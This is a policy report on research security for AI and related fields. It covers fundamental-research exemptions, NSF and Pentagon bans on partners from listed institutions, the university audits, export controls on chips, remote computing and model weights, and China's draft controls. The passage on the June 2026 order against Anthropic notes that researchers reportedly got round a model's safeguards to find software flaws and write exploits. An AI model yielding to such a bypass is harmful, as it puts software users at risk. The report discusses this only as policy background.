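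JASON's best answer was to ask what harm its proposals would do if there were no substantial threat. Requiring disclosure and reading contracts carefully would do little harm, and disclosure would make the academic system fairer anyway. Closing a research field or excluding researchers of a particular nationality would do much more harm if the threat proved small. That supports asking for stronger evidence before adopting more burdensome measures, but does not rule them out.

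### Secrecy remains available where it is needed

This premise is weakest for AI, because a basic result can become a product or part of a weapon within months. In May 2022, for example, researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo posted FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central step in many AI models. Ten months later it was part of PyTorch, one of the most widely used software packages for building such models. Under Directive 189, an agency should consider classification before awarding the grant, when nobody knows what the project will find. Classification also generally applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most company research.

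JASON has acknowledged part of this. A later presentation published by COGR, an association of research institutions, lists the shrinking distance between academic research and applications as a relevant trend but still reaffirms the 2019 findings.

Supporters of openness can reply that speed also reduces how long a secret lasts, and that the Corson panel would not have restricted something that a country with looser controls could supply. As with the drone swarm paper, much of the work needed to build a weapon also comes later, and a government can protect that work without restricting the paper.

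The reply is weakest for a method that is easy to copy and valuable in itself, such as the cheaper way of training discussed earlier. If a student finds one on a federal grant, the agency can only classify it or leave it unrestricted, and the preprint may be online before any official hears of it. An intermediate label would not easily close this gap in the directive, because officials would have to review AI papers before anyone posted them. That would impose the "born controlled" system that JASON rejected on a fast-moving field.

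### Narrowing through grants

In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown described a "potential narrowing" of the protection for fundamental research. The firm's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) reports no change to the export exemption itself. The pressure has come through federal funding, and it concerns whom researchers work with more than what they publish.

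The Pentagon acted first, in January 2026, when it barred fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*. On 9 March it increased the number of government lists it checks in its reviews from four to 13, and stated that universities may not use its money for fundamental research with any entity on them. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) says that co-writing a paper with someone from a listed institution can require a university to take protective steps. The law firm calls this a real challenge because some papers have many authors, some of whom contributed very little.

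In July NSF announced a similar ban for fiscal year 2027. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* would also bar senior researchers from holding a post at a listed entity, or taking research support from one, during their grant.

The Pentagon then ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk their federal funding. It told them to end "problematic partnerships" where necessary and report by 31 August. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that by October institutions were cutting ties to comply. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, maintains that American research "remains open" and lists a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities among its key measures.

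None of these measures forbids researchers to publish, but they are in tension with Directive 189, which protects the conduct of unclassified research as well as its reporting. Choosing a partner is part of conducting research. An agency can respond that it is only declining to fund the work. This is a reasonable defence for the funded project, but a weaker one for NSF's planned rule on outside posts and support, which would also affect researchers' work that NSF does not fund. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law, because the directive makes an exception for statutes. A bill introduced in September 2025, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, would bar federal funding for fundamental research with Chinese universities that support national defence, among others.

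### A university model trained on a company's computers

Suppose a university team trains a language model on a company's chips. The company charges nothing, but the team signs a confidentiality agreement. Whether the model counts as fundamental research depends on what the agreement covers.

The research remains exempt if the company restricts publication only of its own information, such as the design of its computing cluster. The company may read the draft paper to check that it contains none of this information. The cluster design is not a result of the research, though, so if it is export-controlled, the university may need a licence before showing it to a foreign student.

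If the agreement lets the company veto the paper, the team is not free to publish, and the exemption does not apply unless the company later gives up its veto. A common compromise is to publish the paper but keep the weights confidential, in which case the exemption covers the published findings but not the weights. Even so, sharing the weights with a foreign colleague may well not require a licence. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 attempt to control the most advanced closed models, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports.

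Two universities could therefore train identical models and have different legal duties because their lawyers accepted different clauses in their research agreements. The fundamental research concept works well as a protection for scientists who publish, but it is a poor measure of danger. A government worried about what a model can do needs a separate test of its capabilities, and a university needs to read the agreement before training starts.

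### The European maxim

European policy uses a looser formula: research should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The phrase became familiar through EU guidance on sharing research data, and officials now apply it to international cooperation as well. It allows for degrees of openness. Under it, a team could publish its paper, give vetted researchers access to the dataset and keep the model weights private. Under Directive 189, a federal agency can only classify research or leave it unrestricted, unless a statute provides otherwise.

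That flexibility suits AI, where the paper, the code and the weights carry different risks. But the maxim does not define "necessary". An American official who wants secrecy under the directive must follow a formal procedure, whereas a nervous European administrator can close a project gradually without ever having to justify it. European export law also protects less research. Its exemption for "basic scientific research" covers work not aimed mainly at a practical goal, so an applied project on drone coordination that would qualify in the United States might need a licence in Europe before the team shares its unpublished results abroad. To keep the maxim's flexibility without gradual closure, a European government would have to say who decides what is necessary and require that person to give reasons.

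## Export controls on AI knowledge, models and computing

Ordinary export law covers AI research outside the exemption for fundamental research, as well as goods such as chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used this law mainly to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips. It has also tried to extend the law to model weights, rented computing power and, for 18 days in June 2026, any foreigner's use of two American models.

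### How a licence decision works

An American supplier that wants to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to a company in Shanghai first looks for the chip on the *control list*, which describes items by their technical features. Most ordinary goods match no entry and can go to most places without a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which measures them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a score that rises with the number of operations a chip performs per second and the length of the numbers it handles.

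Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its *destination*. American rules sort countries into groups, and the strictest controls on AI chips apply to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The supplier could send an H200 to a German company in Berlin without a licence, but not to a Chinese company's subsidiary there, because the controls also cover buyers whose parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises.

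The supplier then checks the *end user* against restricted-party lists, above all the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the US government considers a security risk. A listed organisation can try to buy through a subsidiary that the list does not name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the extension that November, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

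An unlisted item can still require a licence because of its *end use*, for example if the supplier knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear weapons or missiles, or for military intelligence in certain countries.

If a licence is required under any of these tests, the supplier applies and officials make a *licence decision* under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means that they will normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. Applications to sell the H200 to China faced a presumption of denial until 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below both 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed to case-by-case review. To qualify, the supplier must certify that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and that shipments to China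 and Macau will not exceed half of its American shipments of the same chip. An independent American laboratory must test samples. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the supplier must list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. A Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip, even though its parent might get a licence to receive it in China.

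Wilfully breaking the rules is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also ban offenders from exporting, and it can impose civil fines without proving intent, so a university could be fined for an honest mistake.

### Exports by email, teaching and conversation

Technical knowledge is harder for customs officers to inspect than a shipment of chips because it can leave in an email, a video call or a person's memory. In export law, this is an *intangible transfer*. American rules on "technology" cover the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, so explaining a controlled manufacturing step in conversation can count as a transfer, just as sending the drawing can. Mayer Brown notes that a transfer may happen through access, training or collaboration.

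Under the American *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technical knowledge or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exempts refugees and permanent residents of the United States. It covers knowledge rather than equipment, so a foreign student can generally operate a controlled machine without a licence if nobody reveals how to build or maintain it.

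Britain and the European Union have no general deemed export rule. Their laws cover sending listed technology out of their territory, including by email or by opening a file abroad, but usually not showing it to a foreigner within it. Both make narrow exceptions. Britain controls the sharing of knowledge inside the country if the person sharing it knows it will help a foreign programme for weapons of mass destruction. EU rules on technical assistance can cover teaching a temporary visitor from outside the EU if the teaching relates to such weapons or certain military uses.

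### Renting chips instead of buying them

A remote user sends commands to a computer and receives results, but the chips do not move. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power remotely was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds that BIS took the same view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it or receive its code. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent access to them in Malaysia.

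The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in group D:5 or Macau. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Unless the buyer is an American company, exporters also now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

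The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 760 H200s by Nvidia's published figures. It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system, so a Chinese company could apparently stay within the rule by renting smaller amounts from unconnected operators. This would work for many smaller jobs but would be awkward for one very large training run, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly. The rule requires a licence for supplying the chips or changing their use, but ordinary log-ins below the threshold still don't need one.

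### Model weights, and the order of June 2026

The United States has had one listed control on model weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, created entry 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though the entry formally remained until November 2026.

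On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Fable was essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. Researchers had reportedly found a way round these safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

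The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

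Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal claims in the letter: that a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, is a controlled item, and that letting someone use a model through an API is an export. Three BIS opinions supporting the opposite view on the second claim were still on the bureau's website. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The letter applied to all foreigners, although its stated legal basis included a provision on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

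On 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign employees and some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). That restored access but did not settle whether the department could impose a similar order again. A week later a British parliamentary committee warned that the country's scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports. A research group abroad that relied on an American model could now lose access to it in the middle of an experiment.

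### What the three jurisdictions control now

Britain and the EU base their export control lists largely on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which dual-use goods and weapons to control. Neither has copied the American system of AI chip rules, although their entries for powerful computers and advanced electronics cover some of the same hardware. The EU has a common list, but each member state decides on its own licences.

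| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Licence for China, other embargoed countries and some others, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Licence if the hardware meets a listed technical entry or has a controlled end use | Same approach; the EU extended its entries for advanced computing hardware in 2025 |
| Model weights | No entry for them since November 2026; end-user and end-use rules still apply | No entry for them; end-use rules still apply | No entry for them; end-use rules still apply |
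| Unpublished technical knowledge | Licence for listed technology sent abroad or, in many cases, shown to a foreign national at home | Licence for listed technology sent abroad; narrow rule at home | Licence for listed technology sent outside the EU; narrow rule at home |
| Remote use of computing | Mostly free, but large-scale supply to Chinese-owned companies can require a licence for the chips | No general control | No general control |

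American, British and German export controls do not cover published information. For a university, the largest difference between them is the American deemed export rule, which requires a laboratory to check its members' nationalities before sharing certain files with them. A British or German laboratory mainly has to check what leaves the country.

### China's draft list

China also restricts technology exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of controlled technologies that would add 40 entries, 23 of them on AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, which means exporters could apply for permission. The prohibited technologies would include the core methods of large models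 trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve defence or core government work, and designs for AI chips with stacked components.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running a restricted model overseas but not foreign customers' access to one through an API. This is nearly the reverse of the June order on Anthropic, which treated API access as an export. Technology already made public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Foreign researchers could therefore keep using the Chinese open-weight models they already have. Their access to new releases is less certain, because simplified licensing implies that some developers would still need permission before releasing a model.

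The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). There was still no final list in early December, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance under the draft since 16 October. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that this requirement lasts until the final list takes effect. A foreign university with a Chinese partner now has to check whether each file is covered by its own country's law, China's, or both.

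### One student, four acts

A Chinese citizen on a student visa is doing a doctorate in computer engineering at an American university. Neither the student nor any past employer is on a restricted-party list.

The student needs no licence to read a published algorithm, even one with an obvious military use, because published information is outside the export regulations. The supervisor may also explain the algorithm and help the student to program it, provided that the explanation does not draw on controlled material. The same is true under British and EU law.

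Next, a company that works with the laboratory shares unpublished design data for a chip, and the student asks to see them. The exemption for fundamental research does not cover data that a company supplies, so the university has to find out which control list entry covers the data before showing the student the file. If the entry controls technology for China on ordinary national security grounds, showing the file is a deemed export and needs a licence. The answer can differ for an AI chip, because BIS left deemed exports out of the special controls it introduced on those chips in 2022. In Britain or Germany, the student could normally see either kind of file in the laboratory, but the university would need a licence before emailing listed design data to China.

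The student then downloads model weights. The weights of an open-weight model count as published, so export controls don't restrict the download. If the weights belong to the university's own unreleased model, the university probably needs no licence to share them, because no American list entry now covers them as weights. It would need one if it knew that they were destined for Chinese military intelligence, or if the Commerce Department had sent it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Britain and the EU also have no entry for weights. The student still needs the university's permission, which it may refuse for contractual or security reasons.

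Finally, the student needs no licence to log in to the university's computing cluster and train a model. Using the chips does not reveal how to make them, and the November rule concerns large-scale supply to Chinese-owned companies, not use by a student at an American university. If the student graduates, joins a Chinese company and keeps the log-in, the university should review that access. Using a few dozen chips would still be far below the threshold, but any controlled software or documents the student could download through the account would now be an ordinary export to China.

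Only one of the four acts is likely to need a licence, and it is the hardest for an outsider to notice.

### Do these controls fit AI research?

Critics argue that export controls suit AI poorly, because lists go out of date and nobody can take back knowledge once it has spread. The record supports their point about lists. After BIS set its first limits on AI chips in 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within them, and BIS took a year to tighten the rule. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the model behind its R1 system on H800s. The list entry for model weights lasted 22 months without restricting anyone.

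In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) treats DeepSeek's R1, released with open weights in January 2025, as evidence that restrictions cannot stop capable models from emerging. That is true, but DeepSeek succeeded partly with H800 chips, which the first rule had failed to cover. The case is therefore better evidence that the threshold was badly set than that controlling chips is futile.

Gomes also argues that restrictions push users towards smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and models on private computers, where nobody can monitor them. The US Department of Justice broke up one network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Such cases show that people evade the controls, but also that the controls make chips scarce, since buyers would not need smugglers if they could get the chips legally. According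 to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China had about 15%. Export controls plausibly explain part of this gap, though the United States was also spending far more.

The case for controls is therefore strongest for hardware. Few companies can make advanced chips, and customs officers can inspect shipments of them. Buyers cannot copy the chips, so each stolen or smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. Controls on named users are also useful, but they do not cover those users' unnamed subsidiaries while the rule on subsidiaries is suspended.

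The effect of withholding a model depends largely on what substitutes users can get. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assumes that members of a group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the share still affected after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey's example uses a rate of 0.95 for well-resourced adversaries, such as a foreign state, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain shared software. After one year, the restriction would still hold back 50% of the defenders it was meant to protect but only 39% of the adversaries it was meant to stop.

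These rates are assumptions, and a government would have to estimate them for each capability. Commey warns that the result does not make release the better policy, because casual criminals may have no substitute and a released model cannot be taken back. But the calculation shows the weakness of the June order, since foreign intelligence services had other routes to similar abilities, including theft, while a company in Canada that had done nothing wrong lost its tool. A control limited to named military and intelligence users would have been much easier to justify, though harder to enforce at an hour's notice.

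Unpublished chip designs and unreleased model weights are harder to control than chips but easier to control than published papers. They are as easy to copy as a paper, but only a few organisations hold them, so a licence requirement can reach every lawful holder if it applies before the first uncontrolled copy leaves. Licensing does not stop thieves, and export law can do little about them beyond giving prosecutors another charge. Protecting these files depends mainly on who can open them and whether the laboratory notices when someone copies them.

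## Conditions attached to research funding

A government can refuse to fund a research partnership that it has no legal power to forbid. Export controls cover listed goods and knowledge regardless of who funds the work, but they do not cover published research. Conditions on government funding apply only to the research it pays for, and can restrict otherwise legal activities such as co-writing an open paper with a colleague at a military-linked university.

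Grants are a government's strongest means of influencing universities. Nobody is entitled to one, so an agency can refuse an application before the work starts, without proving any wrongdoing. Few universities could easily absorb the loss. The University of Kentucky received $37.3 million in fiscal year 2026 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), its second-largest federal funder, according to the university's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Applicants must also certify that they meet the conditions. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money through false statements.

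### Disclosure, training, review and bans

*Disclosure* requires applicants to tell the funder about their other posts, grants and support in kind, including foreign ones. It prevents nothing by itself, but it lets the agency assess ties it would otherwise not know about. It also makes concealment an offence that prosecutors can prove. A jury convicted Lieber of lying about his involvement in a Chinese programme, which might have been lawful if he had disclosed it.

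*Training* teaches researchers to recognise risks, such as contracts with hidden obligations. It is cheap, but a certificate shows only that a researcher completed the course.

In a *case-by-case risk review*, officials look at the project, the people and the partner. They can approve the grant, refuse it or ask for *mitigation*, which means changes that reduce the risk. For example, a university might keep the raw data on its own server or remove a foreign partner from one part of the work.

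A *ban on listed partners* removes that judgement. The funder will not pay for any collaboration with a partner on the list, however harmless the project.

### From disclosure to case-by-case review

American agencies adopted these conditions in roughly that order. NSPM-33, the presidential memorandum of January 2021, directed them to strengthen and standardise disclosure, and Congress had just required applicants to declare their funding sources. Agencies did not agree on common disclosure forms until December 2023, and six of the main research funders were using them by February 2026, according to *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a summary by AAU, an association of leading research universities. The memorandum also required universities receiving more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run a security programme. Five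 years later, universities were still waiting for agencies to implement the certification for these programmes.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added three conditions to research funding. Researchers must certify that they do not belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, which roughly means one linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that imposes improper duties, such as hiding the contract. They must also complete security training before they apply. Universities must report to the National Science Foundation each year any support of $50,000 or more from countries of concern. The Association of American Universities notes that the Act also required that agencies' policies on talent programmes not prohibit international collaboration.

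The training requirement took effect at the Department of Energy in May 2025, at the National Institutes of Health in May 2026 and at NASA in August 2026. NSF (2025) told universities in a November 2025 notice that it would require the new certifications with every proposal from 2 December. The agencies accept the same training module, so a researcher who applies to several of them needs to take only one course.

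In June 2024, NSF announced Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST), a process for reviewing individual projects. Officials would examine researchers' current positions and sources of support, whether their disclosures were complete, and whether the work had foreseeable national security uses. If they had concerns, they would discuss with the university how to mitigate them. JASON, a scientific advisory group, recommended a similar project-by-project approach that year. NSF planned to introduce TRUST in three phases, starting with a pilot on quantum research in fiscal year 2025.

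### NSF turns to a ban

NSF announced a different approach in a letter to researchers on 8 July 2026. It plans to bar the use of its money for research with entities on restricted-party lists or their employees. NSF wrote that mitigation was "not sufficient" for these projects because the government had already decided that the entities' behaviour warranted restrictions. Senior researchers and their universities will have to certify compliance when they apply.

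NSF's planned funding ban draws on 12 restricted party lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. *Science* reported that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions (excerpted by SEJ as *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*).

Universities disagreed about when NSF's ban would start. NSF tied the ban to a new guide for grant applicants and said it intended to act in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the earliest possible start date. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* gives 1 October as the intended date, whereas the University of Kentucky told its staff that the changes might come "as early as" then. The date was not fixed, because the guide was still a draft on 10 September, when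 *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026) described the objections of a federation of biology societies. Researchers had reason to prepare anyway, because the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page reports that NSF had already begun to incorporate the restrictions.

NSF had not defined "collaboration", which was a harder problem for applicants. The University of Kentucky expected a broad reading that might include co-authorship. The University of Rochester warned that the ban would also affect work with its own former students and postdoctoral researchers if they joined a listed institution. A doctoral student who took a job at a listed institution in Harbin could therefore become a prohibited partner before a joint paper was finished.

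### The Section 1286 list

The Pentagon's "Section 1286" list concerns research, whereas most restricted-party lists began as tools of trade or procurement. It is named after a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, in which Congress told the Pentagon to work with universities on protecting defence research. The Pentagon published the list in 2023, alongside a policy of reviewing its fundamental research projects for risk. At that stage, the involvement of a listed partner was a reason to review a proposal more closely.

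Congress then barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution. The ban took effect in October 2025, at the start of fiscal year 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* extends the ban to the institution's employees and to the use of its equipment.

Despite its title, that document is the July 2026 edition. It names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. The Pentagon added more than 25, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the University of Illinois. Fudan University was also among the additions. Earlier editions concentrated on institutions with military links, such as Beihang University, which specialises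 in aerospace. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, called the addition of leading civilian universities "a watershed moment in US science policy" in China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026).

The list gives each institution's name and country but no reason for its inclusion, so a university cannot tell from it whether the concern is a weapons laboratory or a recruitment scheme. The list is also inconsistent in how much of an institution it covers. It includes all of Shanghai Jiao Tong University but only the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, which is at least as strong in AI. The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences reads "and select affiliates" and then names ten, so it is unclear whether the academy's many other institutes count.

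### The audits of 30 universities

The Pentagon's order of 17 August 2026 gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their ties to institutions on this list. They included Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, but also small institutions such as Drake University in Iowa. The notices covered organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes too, according to ClearanceJobs. (Confucius Institutes are language and culture centres backed by the Chinese government. American universities that host one cannot get Pentagon money.)

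The order went further than the funding ban, which concerns research that the Pentagon pays for. It required the universities to examine all their academic, financial and research connections to the listed institutions. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Hollingsworth (2026) reports in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* that the council had helped to develop the first version of the list, and that Spreitzer feared universities would have to answer for partnerships older than the list.

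The Pentagon announced on 19 October that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with listed entities. The audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of them precautionary steps against unlisted organisations. Officials praised seven universities for going "above and beyond". They announced no loss of funding for any university but hinted at further audits, according to Harper (*Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*, 2026).

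These results are less clear than they sound. *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success* (Custer, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 17 of the universities' replies. Many of these universities had already planned to end the programmes or had partnerships that involved no sensitive technology, and six intended to keep at least some ties to Chinese institutions. This is compatible with "fully mitigated" if the Pentagon accepted safeguards instead of termination. It is harder to reconcile with the claim by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, quoted in *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), that the department went "30-for-30" in working with universities to terminate relationships.

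Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then described the 80 as "propaganda cells" that had replaced Confucius Institutes to steal intellectual property. Some of the terminated programmes may have been successors to Confucius Institutes, but the Pentagon's own release describes the 80 as actions to end ties with listed institutions and others, not as 80 organisations. The audits are good evidence that universities act within weeks when their funding is threatened, but they don't reliably show how much research the universities had been losing.

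### A rule for every agency

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal grant rules, proposed a much wider change on 29 May 2026. The proposal would revise the Uniform Guidance, the common rulebook for federal grants, and give political appointees more power over awards that agencies have traditionally based on scientific peer review. OMB cited the Wolf Amendment, which bars the use of NASA money for bilateral work with China, as a model for restricting foreign collaboration across government.

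The public sent nearly 500,000 comments. *The Washington Post* analysed 50,000 of them and found that at least 88% opposed the rule, according to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026). China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the outcome, but opposition was also strong in Congress. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the proposal "would politicize the grant process", according to APLU (2026), an association of public universities. Congress used a stopgap funding measure to bar OMB from finalising or implementing the rule before 11 December 2026, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). OMB can proceed after that date unless Congress extends the block.

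The block does not stop NSF from rewriting its guide. *Congress Froze the OMB Grant Rule Until December 11* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, points out that the clause targets OMB's rule, while NSF is acting under its own legal authority. NSF's draft received just over 3,000 comments.

A statute would set a firmer rule. In May, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026). It would bar recipients of any federal research award from using the money to work with listed entities. The Senate has a bill of the same name.

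### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Under Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, in effect since 2024, the federal granting agencies refuse an application if the project aims to advance a listed sensitive technology and a member of the team has a current affiliation with, or support from, a listed institution. The government publishes both lists, and the second names about 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The policy allows a team member from a listed institution if the project only uses a sensitive technology or is in an unrelated field, such as medieval history. Because AI is a listed technology, almost any project meant to improve AI methods meets the first condition, and the decision then depends on affiliation alone.

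UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, makes universities responsible under its funding terms for checking partners and managing the risks. It has no list of forbidden universities. Applicants state which countries their collaborators work in and whether the project falls within the sensitive areas of the National Security and Investment Act, which include AI and advanced robotics. UKRI can then ask how the university will control the risks. The effectiveness of these terms depends heavily on how well the university checks its partners and manages the risks.

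The EU restricts who may join projects under Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission can limit a call for proposals to organisations from member states and selected partner countries to protect the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. It has excluded organisations established in China from "innovation actions", which develop research towards a product. Chinese universities can join other projects if the call admits them, but they have generally had to bring their own funding.

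### One proposal, five funders

A robotics professor wants a three-year grant to study how small ground robots can navigate buildings without satellite signals. The method would suit warehouses and rescue teams, and also soldiers clearing a building. A lecturer at the Harbin Institute of Technology would write part of the mapping software and co-author the papers. The team plans to publish its results and code. The institute is on both the Section 1286 list and the Commerce Department's Entity List.

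Suppose that the professor works in each funder's own territory in turn.

| Funder | Before October 2026 | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Possible, with disclosure and perhaps safeguards | Barred once the new policy takes effect |
| Pentagon | Barred since October 2025 | Barred |
| Canadian granting agencies | Barred | Barred |
| UKRI | Possible if the university can manage the risks | No change |
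| Horizon Europe | Harbin excluded from innovation actions; otherwise depends on the call | No change |

Until recently, the professor would have declared any outside posts and support to NSF, certified the training and described the lecturer's role. Officials might have asked the team to keep Harbin out of tests in realistic buildings. Under the new policy, the professor can't truthfully certify the proposal if it includes the lecturer. The two could still write papers together on research that NSF does not fund, as long as the professor holds no post at Harbin and takes no research support from it. But if an NSF-funded student fixes a bug in the shared mapping code, it is hard to say whether the next joint paper is NSF-funded work.

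The Pentagon would have reviewed the same proposal for risk in 2024, but has had to refuse it since October 2025. If the lecturer worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong, the ban would start on 23 July 2026, only because that university joined the list that day. If the lecturer moved to a robotics laboratory at Tsinghua, the Section 1286 ban would not apply.

In Canada the proposal fails because it aims to advance robotics and includes someone from a listed institution. It might pass if the team used existing navigation software to study how warehouse staff react to robots. A British university could go ahead with the project if it was satisfied that its safeguards were adequate and could convince UKRI of this if asked. The university might let the lecturer work only on simulated buildings and keep the test recordings in Britain.

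Horizon Europe's participation rules apply to the organisations that join a project. They would bar Harbin from an innovation action, but they do not obviously cover a lecturer who only co-writes a paper with a participant. The European university would have to judge that risk itself.

### The case for lists

Lists of names are clear and, as the August audits showed, quick to use. A research office with two staff can search a list in minutes, but it needs someone who understands a mapping algorithm to judge whether the algorithm has military value. NSF also argues that matching the Pentagon's approach will make rules more consistent and reduce paperwork.

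A list of flagged institutions also leaves less room for argument than a review of each project's purpose. A robotics professor can honestly describe a peaceful use for the work, and a reviewer who knows less about robots will struggle to refuse. Moolenaar's case rests on this simplicity. In a statement quoted by Quaggin (2026) in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, he said it is "straightforward" to deny federal money for work with Chinese entities that threaten national security or abuse human rights.

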